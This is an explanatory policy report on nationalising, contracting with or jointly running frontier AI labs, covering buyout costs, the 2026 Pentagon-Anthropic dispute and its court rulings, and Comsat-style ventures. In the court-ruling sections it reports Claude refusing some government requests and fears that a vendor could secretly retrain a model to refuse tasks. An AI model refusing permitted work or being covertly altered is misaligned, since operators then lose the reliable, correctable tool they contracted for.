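The Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property for public use without "just compensation". Courts usually interpret this as fair market value, the price a willing buyer would pay a willing seller. The clause also covers intangible property, which the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) can include trade secrets. The government might therefore owe a great deal even if it took only a copy of a lab's model weights.

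Anthropic has been on the stock market since 19 November, which makes a rough estimate possible. It sold its shares at $83 each, and they closed 17% higher on the first day. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), reported a value of roughly $1.75 trillion at that price. This implies the following number of shares:

$1.75 trillion ÷ ($83 × 1.17) ≈ 18 billion shares

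By 4 December the shares stood about 45% above the offer price, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). Buying all of them would therefore cost:

18 billion × ($83 × 1.45) ≈ $2.2 trillion

For comparison, the Congressional Research Service (2025) puts the annual rate of discretionary spending for fiscal year 2026 at $1.56 trillion. This is the money Congress approves each year for defence and most federal agencies, and it excludes programmes such as Social Security. The Pentagon has asked for $1.1 trillion in ordinary funding for 2027 and another $350 billion through a separate budget process, according to The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

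| Item | Amount | Anthropic's price as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| Federal discretionary spending, 2026 | $1.56 trillion | 1.4 |
| Full Pentagon request, 2027 | $1.45 trillion | 1.5 |
| Pentagon's DPA request, 2027 | $30.4 billion | About 70 |
| Manhattan Project, in 2023 prices | $27 billion | About 80 |

The real price could be quite different. The stock has been volatile, and serious talk of nationalisation would probably push it down before any judge had to value the company. The government would also own a valuable company, which it could buy with borrowed money and sell later, so the eventual cost to taxpayers might be far below $2.2 trillion.

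If the government bought Anthropic, it would also take on the company's roughly $895 billion of spending commitments. Buying the ordinary shares wouldn't bring full control, because the founders' company and the trust would keep their special voting rights. Congress would have to override those rights or find a way to price them. The government would also still have only one lab. Google DeepMind has no shares of its own, so the government would have to separate it from Google.

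Temporary control would be cheaper. The government seized coal mines during a strike in 1943, and in *United States v. Pewee Coal* (1951) the Supreme Court upheld compensation for one operator's losses under government management. The government didn't have to buy the mine. It might similarly run a lab for a year or two and pay for its use, although AI changes so quickly that the company could be worth much less when it was returned.

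### The staff can leave

An AI lab depends on particular people much more than a steel mill does, since a mill can make steel under almost any owner as long as the workers turn up. The Thirteenth Amendment bans forced labour, so the government couldn't simply order those people to stay. The Manhattan Project had the advantage of a world war, which gave scientists a strong reason to join and let the army assign drafted technicians to Los Alamos.

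In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical employee of a frontier lab, argues that a takeover might lose the researchers a lab depends on, and their knowledge with them. Labs have no reliable recipe for a better model, because experiments succeed or fail for reasons that nobody fully understands. Much of the useful knowledge exists only in researchers' heads, so the government can't seize it along with the files. A few specific people can make the difference between a leading lab and a mediocre one. California doesn't enforce non-compete agreements, so they can move to a rival at will, and many are already so rich that a government bonus wouldn't keep them. Meta spent enormous sums on researchers from OpenAI and DeepMind but still hadn't caught up when jhallard was writing in early 2026.

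He also describes how a takeover could go wrong. The government first demands an existing model, which falls behind the frontier within about three months. It then demands a version without the built-in refusals. The staff deliver it, but take twice as long as usual, and three or four senior researchers leave over it. Investors and customers get nervous, and the lab can no longer afford its computing contracts. The government has to rescue it in exchange for board seats, but by then the frontier has moved elsewhere.

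This scenario is invented, and events so far have not matched its financial part. The government tried to punish Anthropic in 2026, yet the company's annualised revenue rose from $14 billion in February to more than $47 billion in May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). Investors then valued it at more than $1.7 trillion. But losing government contracts is much milder than losing control of the company, and customers who admired Anthropic for resisting the Pentagon might not stay with a lab the Pentagon ran.

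The argument about staff is more convincing, but it may not stay true. If AI takes over most of the research, which every lab is working towards, a lab that now needs 200 irreplaceable people might need only 15 executives. A government can control executives more easily, because it can replace them, regulate them or hold them personally liable. The author thinks the government may therefore do best by waiting, and calls this "nationalization by patience". But the same change would also make a hasty seizure more tempting, because a president would have less to lose if the researchers resigned.

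### The case for taking the labs anyway

Ackerman's October column for Zeteo bases much of its argument on statements by current and former lab employees. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10%. Another employee, Jacob Coxon, quit the company and accused it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Ackerman doesn't know whether to believe such forecasts or dismiss them as marketing, and he sees this as part of the problem. The public can't inspect the labs, so it can't tell whether their technology could cause extinction or their claims are fraudulent. He says the owners shouldn't be in charge in either case.

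Ackerman also attacks a draft bill backed by Anthropic that would let regulators block a model if it risked killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing $1 billion in damage. He says this would permit companies to harm up to 50 people at a time. That criticism is unfair, because a threshold for banning a product in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. But the bill does illustrate his wider complaint that the companies are helping to write their own rules.

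Some readers took the column for a bailout proposal, and one pointed out that France had paid industry huge sums for its nationalisations in the 1980s. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, replied that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the DPA to take the companies. But the DPA no longer authorises the government to requisition property, and the Takings Clause requires compensation however dangerous or disreputable the owners are. Congress could regulate the companies so heavily that their shares collapsed, but courts sometimes treat extreme regulation as a taking too.

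Ackerman wants a stronger American left to carry out the takeover. A seizure in 2026 would instead give the models to the Trump administration, and he already worries that AI is becoming embedded in the security state.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders largely avoid the problem of price because their proposal applies only if investors reject OpenAI and Anthropic. They argue that the founders of both companies promised to develop AI for everyone's benefit, but market incentives turned the companies into ordinary corporations guarding their investors' money. Public agencies wouldn't have investors to protect. If the companies' shares collapsed, the government could take over the companies cheaply, as it did with Conrail's railways. Anthropic is worth about $2.2 trillion, so that condition is very far from being met.

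Opponents doubt that the government would be buying anything lasting. Reason's *No One Can Control the Future* (2026) recalls that in the 2010s many politicians thought Facebook was so dominant that the government had to step in, and then teenagers lost interest in it. Bernie Sanders justifies his tax on AI companies' shares by arguing that the public has a claim on AI because AI learned from everyone's writing. Reason rejects this reasoning because all inventions build on earlier ones, and that doesn't make the public their owner. The Facebook example is a good reason not to pay a peak price for a lab. It is less persuasive as an objection to a takeover for safety reasons, since a lab could lose most of its customers and still have a model that can break into computer networks.

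In Congress, the idea has got as far as a proposed study. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a discussion draft of a broad AI law on 18 March 2026 (*Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The draft would have the Department of Energy consider "potential nationalization", but wouldn't authorise anyone to carry it out. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026) lists this study among the provisions that, in the foundation's view, would do irreparable damage to American technological leadership. One supporter, in a statement published by Blackburn's office, praises the draft for strengthening the department's ability to test the most advanced models for strategic risks.

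Congress looks unlikely to pass a nationalisation law before 2029. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, according to The Legal 500, and have promised to scrutinise the Pentagon's recent contracts and investments. To nationalise the labs, they would have to put them under an administration they distrust, and Trump would have to agree to their conditions unless they could override his veto.

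## How does defence contracting work when the product is an AI model?

Without a nationalisation law, the Pentagon buys frontier AI from private companies, as it does most of its equipment, so it has to negotiate for powers that ownership would have given it. In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic failed to agree on who would decide how Claude could be used, and two federal courts then reached opposite conclusions about the Pentagon's response.

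### Three kinds of contract

Under a *cost-plus* contract, the government pays the contractor's allowable costs and adds a fee. This suits work that nobody can price in advance. The government carries the risk of overruns, but it can audit the contractor's books and redirect the work. DuPont's wartime contract for Hanford took this form. Federal law caps the fixed fee on research contracts at 15% of the estimated cost. If the Pentagon wanted a lab to train a model to military specifications, cost-plus would be the natural choice. But a company growing as fast as Anthropic has little reason to accept government auditors and a capped profit.

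Under a *fixed-price* contract, the contractor delivers a specified product for an agreed sum and pays for any overrun. Boeing has lost more than $7 billion this way on the KC-46 tanker aircraft. The government knows what it will pay but has less control over how the contractor does the work. It buys most ready-made software at a fixed price, usually under the vendor's standard licence.

An *other transaction* agreement is a deal that Congress has exempted from most procurement law, including the rulebook for ordinary federal contracts. The two sides can negotiate almost everything, including who owns the resulting technology and whether the government may inspect the company's costs. The Pentagon uses these agreements mainly for prototypes. If it chose the supplier competitively and the prototype works, it can move to production without a second competition. These agreements are quick and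 attract companies that have never sold to the military, but the government gives up protections it would otherwise get automatically.

With AI, who paid for the development probably matters more. The government normally gets broad rights to the technical data when it funds a technology entirely, but usually gets only a licence when a company develops a product with its own money. Private investors and customers paid for the leading models, so the Pentagon can use them only on terms the labs accept.

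### How a model differs from an aircraft

An air force that buys a fighter can check it against a specification before paying, and then decides where to fly it and what to attack. It may need the manufacturer's parts and software for decades, but the manufacturer doesn't build its own view of which missions are acceptable into the aircraft.

AI labs do build such views into their models. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the ruling in one of Anthropic's two lawsuits, Anthropic trains Claude to follow certain values, and this training stays in the weights wherever they are deployed. For example, Anthropic has stopped Claude from helping to make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, according to the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in the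 other lawsuit. For commercial customers, separate software also monitors for harmful use and sometimes intervenes. On Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, that software only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see.

Anthropic also has a usage policy, in which customers promise not to use Claude for certain purposes. In the Pentagon's case, Anthropic couldn't see what the military asked Claude to do and had no technical means of enforcing the policy.

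A delivered model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't alter it or shut it down once it is on a military network. To change its behaviour, Anthropic has to train a new model and supply it as a replacement, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test the replacement before anyone uses it. The Pentagon could therefore keep a model it trusts, but that model would soon fall behind frontier models.

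Testing has limits too, because nobody can read a model's weights the way an engineer reads a blueprint. ABC News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026) reports the government's argument that models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon can't evaluate them like hardware. Military buyers face this problem with every lab's models, and the government conceded in court that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than the others'.

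### The agreements with the labs

By July 2025, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each had a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Harris and Cho write in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that the official purpose was to speed up the military's adoption of advanced AI. According to the Pentagon's award notice, OpenAI's agreement was a fixed-amount prototype deal under the other-transaction authority, and the Pentagon committed only about $2 million at the start. Anthropic's agreement ran for two years.

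These are small sums for the companies. In February 2026 Anthropic's revenue was running at $14 billion a year, so the full $200 million was worth about five days of sales:

$200 million ÷ ($14 billion ÷ 365) ≈ 5 days

That figure greatly understates how involved Anthropic was in government. Intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and Anthropic says it was the first AI company to put frontier models on classified networks. The Pentagon gave it a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In August 2025 Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to supply Claude Gov to all three branches.

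The Pentagon then tightened its terms on 9 January 2026, when Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon in late February, hours after the government punished Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safety layer in OpenAI's deal was "safety theater", according to a leaked memo that the government later used in court. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreements to use models and services from eight technology companies, including xAI and Google but not Anthropic, on its classified systems.

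### Anthropic's two red lines

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI selects and attacks targets without a human decision. According to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026), Anthropic did allow the military to use Claude for weapons development, foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations.

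Anthropic had different reasons for the two restrictions. It thought current models were too unreliable for autonomous weapons, an objection that better models could remove. On surveillance, Amodei argued that AI makes possible things that existing law "was not written to address". For example, agencies can already buy commercial data about Americans without a warrant, and an AI system could combine such records into profiles of millions of people. A promise to stay within the law therefore gives little protection against this kind of surveillance.

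The Pentagon objected to a private company having the final word on how the military used its AI. It said it wanted neither mass surveillance nor weapons without human involvement, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. A commander in the middle of an operation could hardly wait for that approval. The case for the government in Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, is that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business, but creates dangerous uncertainty by reserving control over lawful military uses of a product the mission depends on.

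A real operation added to the distrust. RedState reports that press articles in Anthropic's court filings identify it as the January capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in the operation when talking to a software vendor. Nobody identified any step Anthropic took to stop it, and Amodei later told the Pentagon he had no objection.

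### From threats to designations

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, an official finding that lets agencies exclude a supplier, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. The threats contradicted each other, since the first implied that Anthropic was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it.

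Amodei refused in a public statement on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The next afternoon, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. This ban was potentially the most damaging measure, because Anthropic rents its computing capacity from Amazon and Google, which are military contractors. Government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

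The formal paperwork followed on 3 March under section 3252 of Title 10, the part of federal law that covers the armed forces, and section 4713 of Title 41, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memo in which Michael called Anthropic an unacceptable national security threat. Two days after the memo's date, he emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

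Anthropic sued on 9 March. It needed two lawsuits because challenges under FASCSA go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit), while challenges under the other law start in a trial court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. In Washington, the appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* describes how the judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the problem of courts managing military AI purchases during the war with Iran, which had begun within days of the dispute.

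Other parts of the government wanted more of Anthropic's technology. By April the National Security Agency and NASA were reportedly deploying Mythos, and Amodei was talking with White House officials about further cooperation.

### The California ruling

On 27 August Lin ruled that the measures were unlawful retaliation under the First Amendment. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the measures would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that its speech was a substantial motive for them. The government could still have won by proving that it would have taken the same measures without the speech.

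Much of the evidence came from the government's own words. Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth had complained of the company's "sanctimonious rhetoric". But the usage restrictions had been in place for two years without anyone at the Pentagon calling them a security risk.

The government replied that it would have designated Anthropic even if the company had stayed silent, because it had refused an essential contract term. But the government's lawyers also said the Pentagon feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic couldn't have avoided punishment just by signing. If so, the refusal to sign can't have been the only reason for the designation.

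The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California also found that the Pentagon had broken its own procedures. Its regulations required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time, wrote it instead. The law required the notices to Congress to discuss less intrusive measures, but they didn't. The government had also violated Anthropic's right to due process by giving the company no chance to respond before acting.

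Lin didn't order the Pentagon to buy Claude, and she stressed that it could choose any AI supplier it liked.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The case depended mainly on the meaning of "manipulate". FASCSA covers the risk that someone may "otherwise manipulate" a product to deny or disrupt its use, and the majority held that Anthropic does this whenever it trains Claude to refuse a task. The majority had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but thought they made no legal difference.

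The majority relied on occasions when Claude had refused government requests, and on the dispute over the overseas operation. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a "critical defense system" using Claude might "fail to engage". According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the judges asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and read ambiguities in the law in his favour because national security was involved.

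The evidence of refusals is rather weak. The incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which the government cited repeatedly in California, involved the commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix it. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after delivery. The majority's argument about training is more convincing. A lab that can train a model to refuse one task can train the next version to refuse another, and the buyer might discover this only when it needs the model most. Testing reduces that risk but can't eliminate it.

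FASCSA also requires a finding that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The Pentagon could have ended its contracts with Anthropic, but the majority accepted that Hegseth wanted a clean break, without a slow review of every system that used Claude. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports that the judges were sceptical that the exclusion had damaged Anthropic's reputation, because the company's valuation had since risen above $900 billion.

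### Why the two courts disagreed

The two laws share much of their wording but differ where it mattered.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 (FASCSA) |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Conduct | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Effect on the product or system | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" | Surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" |
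| Ruling on Anthropic | Designation unlawful | Designation lawful |

Section 3252 refers to an adversary who subverts a system, which sounds like a spy or a saboteur. Congress passed the law behind it in 2010 out of concern about attacks through global technology supply chains, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions referred to foreign intelligence, terrorists and "other hostile elements". Lin thought a company that argued openly over its contract didn't fit that description. The D.C. Circuit found her reading of section 3252 reasonable, but decided that FASCSA's broader wording required no bad motive.

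Both courts accepted that Anthropic's public advocacy was constitutionally protected speech, but they disagreed about whether it led to the punishment, and the wording doesn't explain that disagreement. Lin found that the advocacy was a substantial reason for the punishment. The D.C. Circuit found no causal connection, because the Pentagon had tolerated the advocacy for years and acted only when Anthropic refused the contract term. Lin had considered the same sequence of events and concluded that a quiet refusal wouldn't have led to a public blacklisting.

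They also disagreed about due process. Lin found no emergency that justified acting without notice. The D.C. Circuit thought the Pentagon needed to move quickly and could hear Anthropic's objections afterwards. It treated the lack of advance notice as harmless because Anthropic's reply wouldn't have changed Hegseth's decision. That reasoning makes the right to a prior hearing weaker the more firmly an official has made up their mind.

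Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, reading "otherwise manipulate" in light of the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". In her view the phrase covers only subversive or deceptive manipulation, so it doesn't apply to an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that contractors would now have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's best answer is that Congress wrote "maliciously" beside one verb and could have written it beside "manipulate" too. But according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as defining "manipulate" as "arrange, operate, or control", which is broad enough to cover what almost any software company does to its own software.

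On 13 October, Anthropic asked either the same three judges or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the majority misread the law, excused the missing notice, departed from the court's own due process precedents and ignored evidence of retaliation. The complaint in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) is that the majority relied on a dictionary when Congress had explained which threats it had in mind. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

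When Morse (2026) assessed the petition on 20 November in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, the court had not announced a decision. He thinks the full court will probably take the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Such petitions usually fail, but a dissent and a conflicting ruling on the same facts improve the odds.

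### What refusal costs

Both rulings stand for now. Lin's injunction blocks the section 3252 designation and the wider federal ban, but the Pentagon can still keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work. According to a guide on Mondaq, contractors may generally still use Claude for unrelated business, and they need not remove it from military work until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Steptoe said in October that the Pentagon had not yet posted the exclusion order on the government's contracting database, which it must do to apply the ban broadly.

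Anthropic had expected the measures to do more damage than they did. It told the California court that the full set could cut its defence-related revenue by 50–100% and cost it billions of dollars in 2026. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns, and one partner with a multimillion-dollar contract switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. But Anthropic's total revenue kept growing rapidly.

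Few traditional defence contractors could take that risk. Lockheed Martin makes more than 70% of its sales to the US government, so a similar exclusion would threaten its survival. If the labs became defence contractors on the Boeing model, as Aschenbrenner suggested, they would gradually lose the commercial independence that let Anthropic refuse.

Anthropic's refusal kept the military from using Claude on terms the company rejected, but Anthropic couldn't impose the same limits on other suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns. One lab's refusal mostly affects which lab gets the contract. Preventing a particular military use of AI would require every capable lab to refuse it or Congress to forbid it.

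The Pentagon didn't get everything it wanted either. It could exclude Anthropic, but it never used the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply an unrestricted Claude. If the state had owned Anthropic outright, it could have ordered the restrictions removed, provided enough staff stayed to do the work.

The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply well beyond AI. National Law Review points out that an online software provider can cut off a customer who doesn't pay, which would "deny" the government the use of a product. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply-chain risk by refusing to send its staff into a war zone without enough protection. Under the majority's reading, having good reasons to refuse wouldn't protect the company.

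## What would a joint venture between cloud providers, labs and the state look like?

In a joint venture, the government would have seats on the board and own part of whatever the venture built. It would argue about permitted uses earlier than it did with Anthropic, whose dispute with the Pentagon came after the military already depended on Claude. Aschenbrenner mentions the idea in only half a sentence. The closest parallels are a satellite company that Congress created in 1962, a chip-research consortium from the 1980s, and two detailed proposals for international AI projects.

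### What each party would bring and want

The cloud providers would bring data centres and chips. In return they would want steady rent for their new buildings, a share of the profits and the right to sell the venture's models to their own customers.

The labs would bring model weights, training methods and the people who understand them. In return, they would want cheaper computing and some protection from a takeover. A venture that took on Anthropic's computing contracts, for example, would relieve the company of an enormous liability. But the labs would be in the weakest position after signing, because they couldn't take back weights and methods that their partners had already learned to use. Data centres have a market price, and their owners could lease them to someone else.

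The state would bring secure sites, vetted staff and counter-intelligence. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield of Cambridge University argues that the state's main contribution would be to broker the deal and then get land, permits and electricity quickly. It could also promise to buy products that don't exist yet. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) that governments commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, so that Nvidia and the chip manufacturer TSMC can expand with less risk. The state would want early access, tight control of the weights and a say over release.

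Belfield expects Washington to prefer a partnership to nationalisation partly because of the stock market. Technology companies make up around a third of the value of the S&P 500, and much of that value depends on future profits from AI. A president who cut the companies out of those profits could bring down the whole market.

### Comsat and Intelsat

In 1960 AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone system, told regulators it planned a global satellite network. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), officials disliked the plan because AT&T's satellites needed expensive ground stations and would mainly have served the busy routes to Europe, while the Kennedy administration wanted influence in developing countries. The State and Justice Departments preferred public ownership, but the Pentagon preferred a private system because it thought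 waiting for a new law would take too long.

Congress chose a middle course for communications satellites. Levin (1965), in *Organization and Control of Communications Satellites*, explains that Congress rejected AT&T as sole owner for fear of monopoly, and rejected a government agency largely because the United States had always left communications to private companies. It also rejected the slower option of a venture without the telephone companies.

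In the *Communications Satellite Act of 1962*, Congress authorised the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, as a profit-making company outside the government. It reserved half the shares for telephone and telegraph companies that regulators approved as owners. Anyone could buy the other half, at no more than $100 a share in the first sale, but no single owner in that half could hold more than 10% of the company.

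The carriers and the public each elected six directors, and no carrier could vote for more than three. The president appointed another three with the Senate's consent. These three could therefore break a six-to-six tie between the carriers and the public, but they couldn't block anything on which the other twelve agreed. They weren't government officials. Frederic Donner, whom the president reappointed, was a former chairman of General Motors (White House, 1975), and Neal B. Freeman, a later nominee, ran a media company (White House, *Nomination of Neal B. Freeman To Be a Member of the Board*).

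The state had much more power outside the boardroom. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved the system's technical design, regulated its prices, and had to authorise borrowing and any later share issue. It could also order Comsat to add facilities. The secretary of state could start proceedings to make the company serve a particular country, and the attorney general could sue if it strayed from the purposes of the act. An AI venture modelled on Comsat would need a regulator with authority over model design and prices, and the United States doesn't have one.

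In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Jerome Breslow* (1984), Breslow, Comsat's corporate secretary, recalled that the company's main owners were also its main customers and competitors. AT&T had three directors on the board, the telecoms company ITT two and Hawaiian Telephone one. AT&T was very useful at first, because its executives went to Europe and convinced the state telephone monopolies there that satellites were a serious business. But from the start, Comsat also needed a special committee to check that its contracts with AT&T were fair.

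The board was slow as well. Its first members had run the company before it had any managers, and they found it hard to stop. Until the late 1970s, managers needed the board's approval for any purchase above $100,000. Breslow remembered that Comsat once got permission to bid for a shipping-route company, but a Scandinavian firm bought it first.

The carriers soon began to sell their shares in Comsat but kept all six of their board seats, so in 1969 the U.S. Congress tied seats to shareholdings. AT&T sold all its shares in 1973, after the FCC made this a condition of AT&T entering the domestic satellite business itself. According to the U.S. Code, the special rules on Comsat's board lapsed in March 2000.

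Comsat was also the American member and first manager of Intelsat, the organisation through which the United States and its allies owned the global network from 1964. Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States 60.1% at first and guaranteed it at least 50.5% as more countries joined. Important decisions needed the American votes plus another 12.5%, so some European countries had to agree. The extra requirement fell to 8.5% after 60 days of deadlock over budgets, contracts or launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them. In practice, members made most decisions unanimously.

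Forethought regards early Intelsat as a success. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited continent by 1969, eight years after Kennedy's public commitment. The United States had got favourable terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them later. The new terms, agreed in 1973, capped the US vote at 40% and took management of Intelsat away from Comsat. The members privatised Intelsat in 2001.

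### SEMATECH

SEMATECH was a much more limited venture. Fourteen American chip companies, including Intel, IBM and Texas Instruments, founded it in 1987 because Japanese manufacturers were overtaking them. Its budget was roughly $200 million a year. The members paid about half through dues based on their chip sales, and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, paid the other half. Robert Noyce, a co-founder of Intel, was its first chief executive. Many of its engineers were on loan from the member companies and worked at a shared plant in Austin, Texas.

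SEMATECH never sold chips, and its members kept competing with each other. They first planned to develop manufacturing processes together, but companies were reluctant to show rivals their best methods, so SEMATECH turned to helping their shared equipment suppliers.

American companies regained the largest share of the world chip market in 1993, though it is hard to know how much SEMATECH contributed. Korean competition hurt the Japanese manufacturers, a trade agreement with Japan helped the Americans, and Intel's processors were extremely successful. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated that members spent about $300 million less on research than they otherwise would have, probably because they duplicated less of each other's work. If so, the members had good reason to pay for SEMATECH themselves, and they did after federal funding ended in 1996.

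Labs might accept something similar for AI, such as a jointly owned secure data centre or shared research into protecting weights. Joining a venture that trained frontier models would require much more of them, because they would have to share their training methods, the kind of knowledge that SEMATECH's members kept to themselves.

### Two proposals for AI

Belfield proposes a public-private partnership between the United States, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. The model is the F-35 fighter programme, in which one lead contractor works with subcontractors from several countries, and a country's access depends on how much it pays. Belfield admits that the F-35 is notorious for delays and overspending.

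The partnership would begin with a pilot to train a single frontier model on a computing cluster in the United States. The partners would commit to buying the next generation of chips for it, because other customers would already have ordered the current one. If that worked, they would build a larger cluster every year or two and gradually absorb the remaining private projects. Partner countries could use the models over the internet, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies under inspection, much as nuclear power stations hold enriched uranium. Eventually the partnership might show rival states some of its risk assessments to reassure them that it wasn't preparing a surprise attack.

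Belfield thinks the United States would probably consult its partners and then make the decision itself, because a vote could end in deadlock or leave it in the minority. Allies and companies could object or withdraw. The threat to withdraw would be strongest at the start, before a cloud provider had filled its data centres with the partnership's chips. Companies would share in the profits, but the proposal contains no formula for dividing them.

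Belfield ranks this partnership, private companies and a purely American government project on seven qualities. The partnership comes first on five, including safety and legitimacy, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgement, and the feasibility ranking could matter more than the other six combined.

Forethought's design, "Intelsat for AGI", is more precise, though its author calls it work in progress and expects many details to be wrong. The nine founders would be the Five Eyes intelligence allies (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries that matter to chip production (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Taiwan would not be a founder, to make it easier for China to join later. The organisation would hire one or more labs to build AGI and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times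 larger than the labs could otherwise afford. Half the computing capacity would be in the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights and have a switch to shut down the data centres.

The United States would own 52% of the equity, the other founders 15% between them, and countries that followed the rules 10%. Other countries and companies could buy the remaining 23%, but companies would get no votes. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Releasing a model, publishing its weights or choosing a lab would need a two-thirds majority.

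How much this limits the United States depends on what happens to the companies' missing votes. If they still count towards the total, the United States needs nearly 15 more percentage points, which means almost all the other founders or a good number of newer members. But suppose companies buy the whole 23% and those shares drop out of the count:

52 ÷ (52 + 15 + 10) ≈ 67.5%

The United States would then have two-thirds by itself. The main proposal would solve this problem by also requiring two-thirds of the founders to agree, but the attached draft treaty omits that condition.

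| | Comsat | Intelsat, 1964 terms | Belfield's partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | Carriers and the public | Member countries, mostly through telecoms bodies | Governments and companies | Countries and companies |
| Who decides | Board of 15, three chosen by the president | Members, weighted by use | US government, after consulting | Countries, weighted by equity |
| Who can block a major decision | The FCC, on designs, prices and finance | The US, or the Europeans together, in some cases only for 60 days | US government | The US, or enough of the others |
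| Profits | Dividends | In proportion to capital invested | Shared, with no formula | By equity, including 10% for countries that follow the rules |
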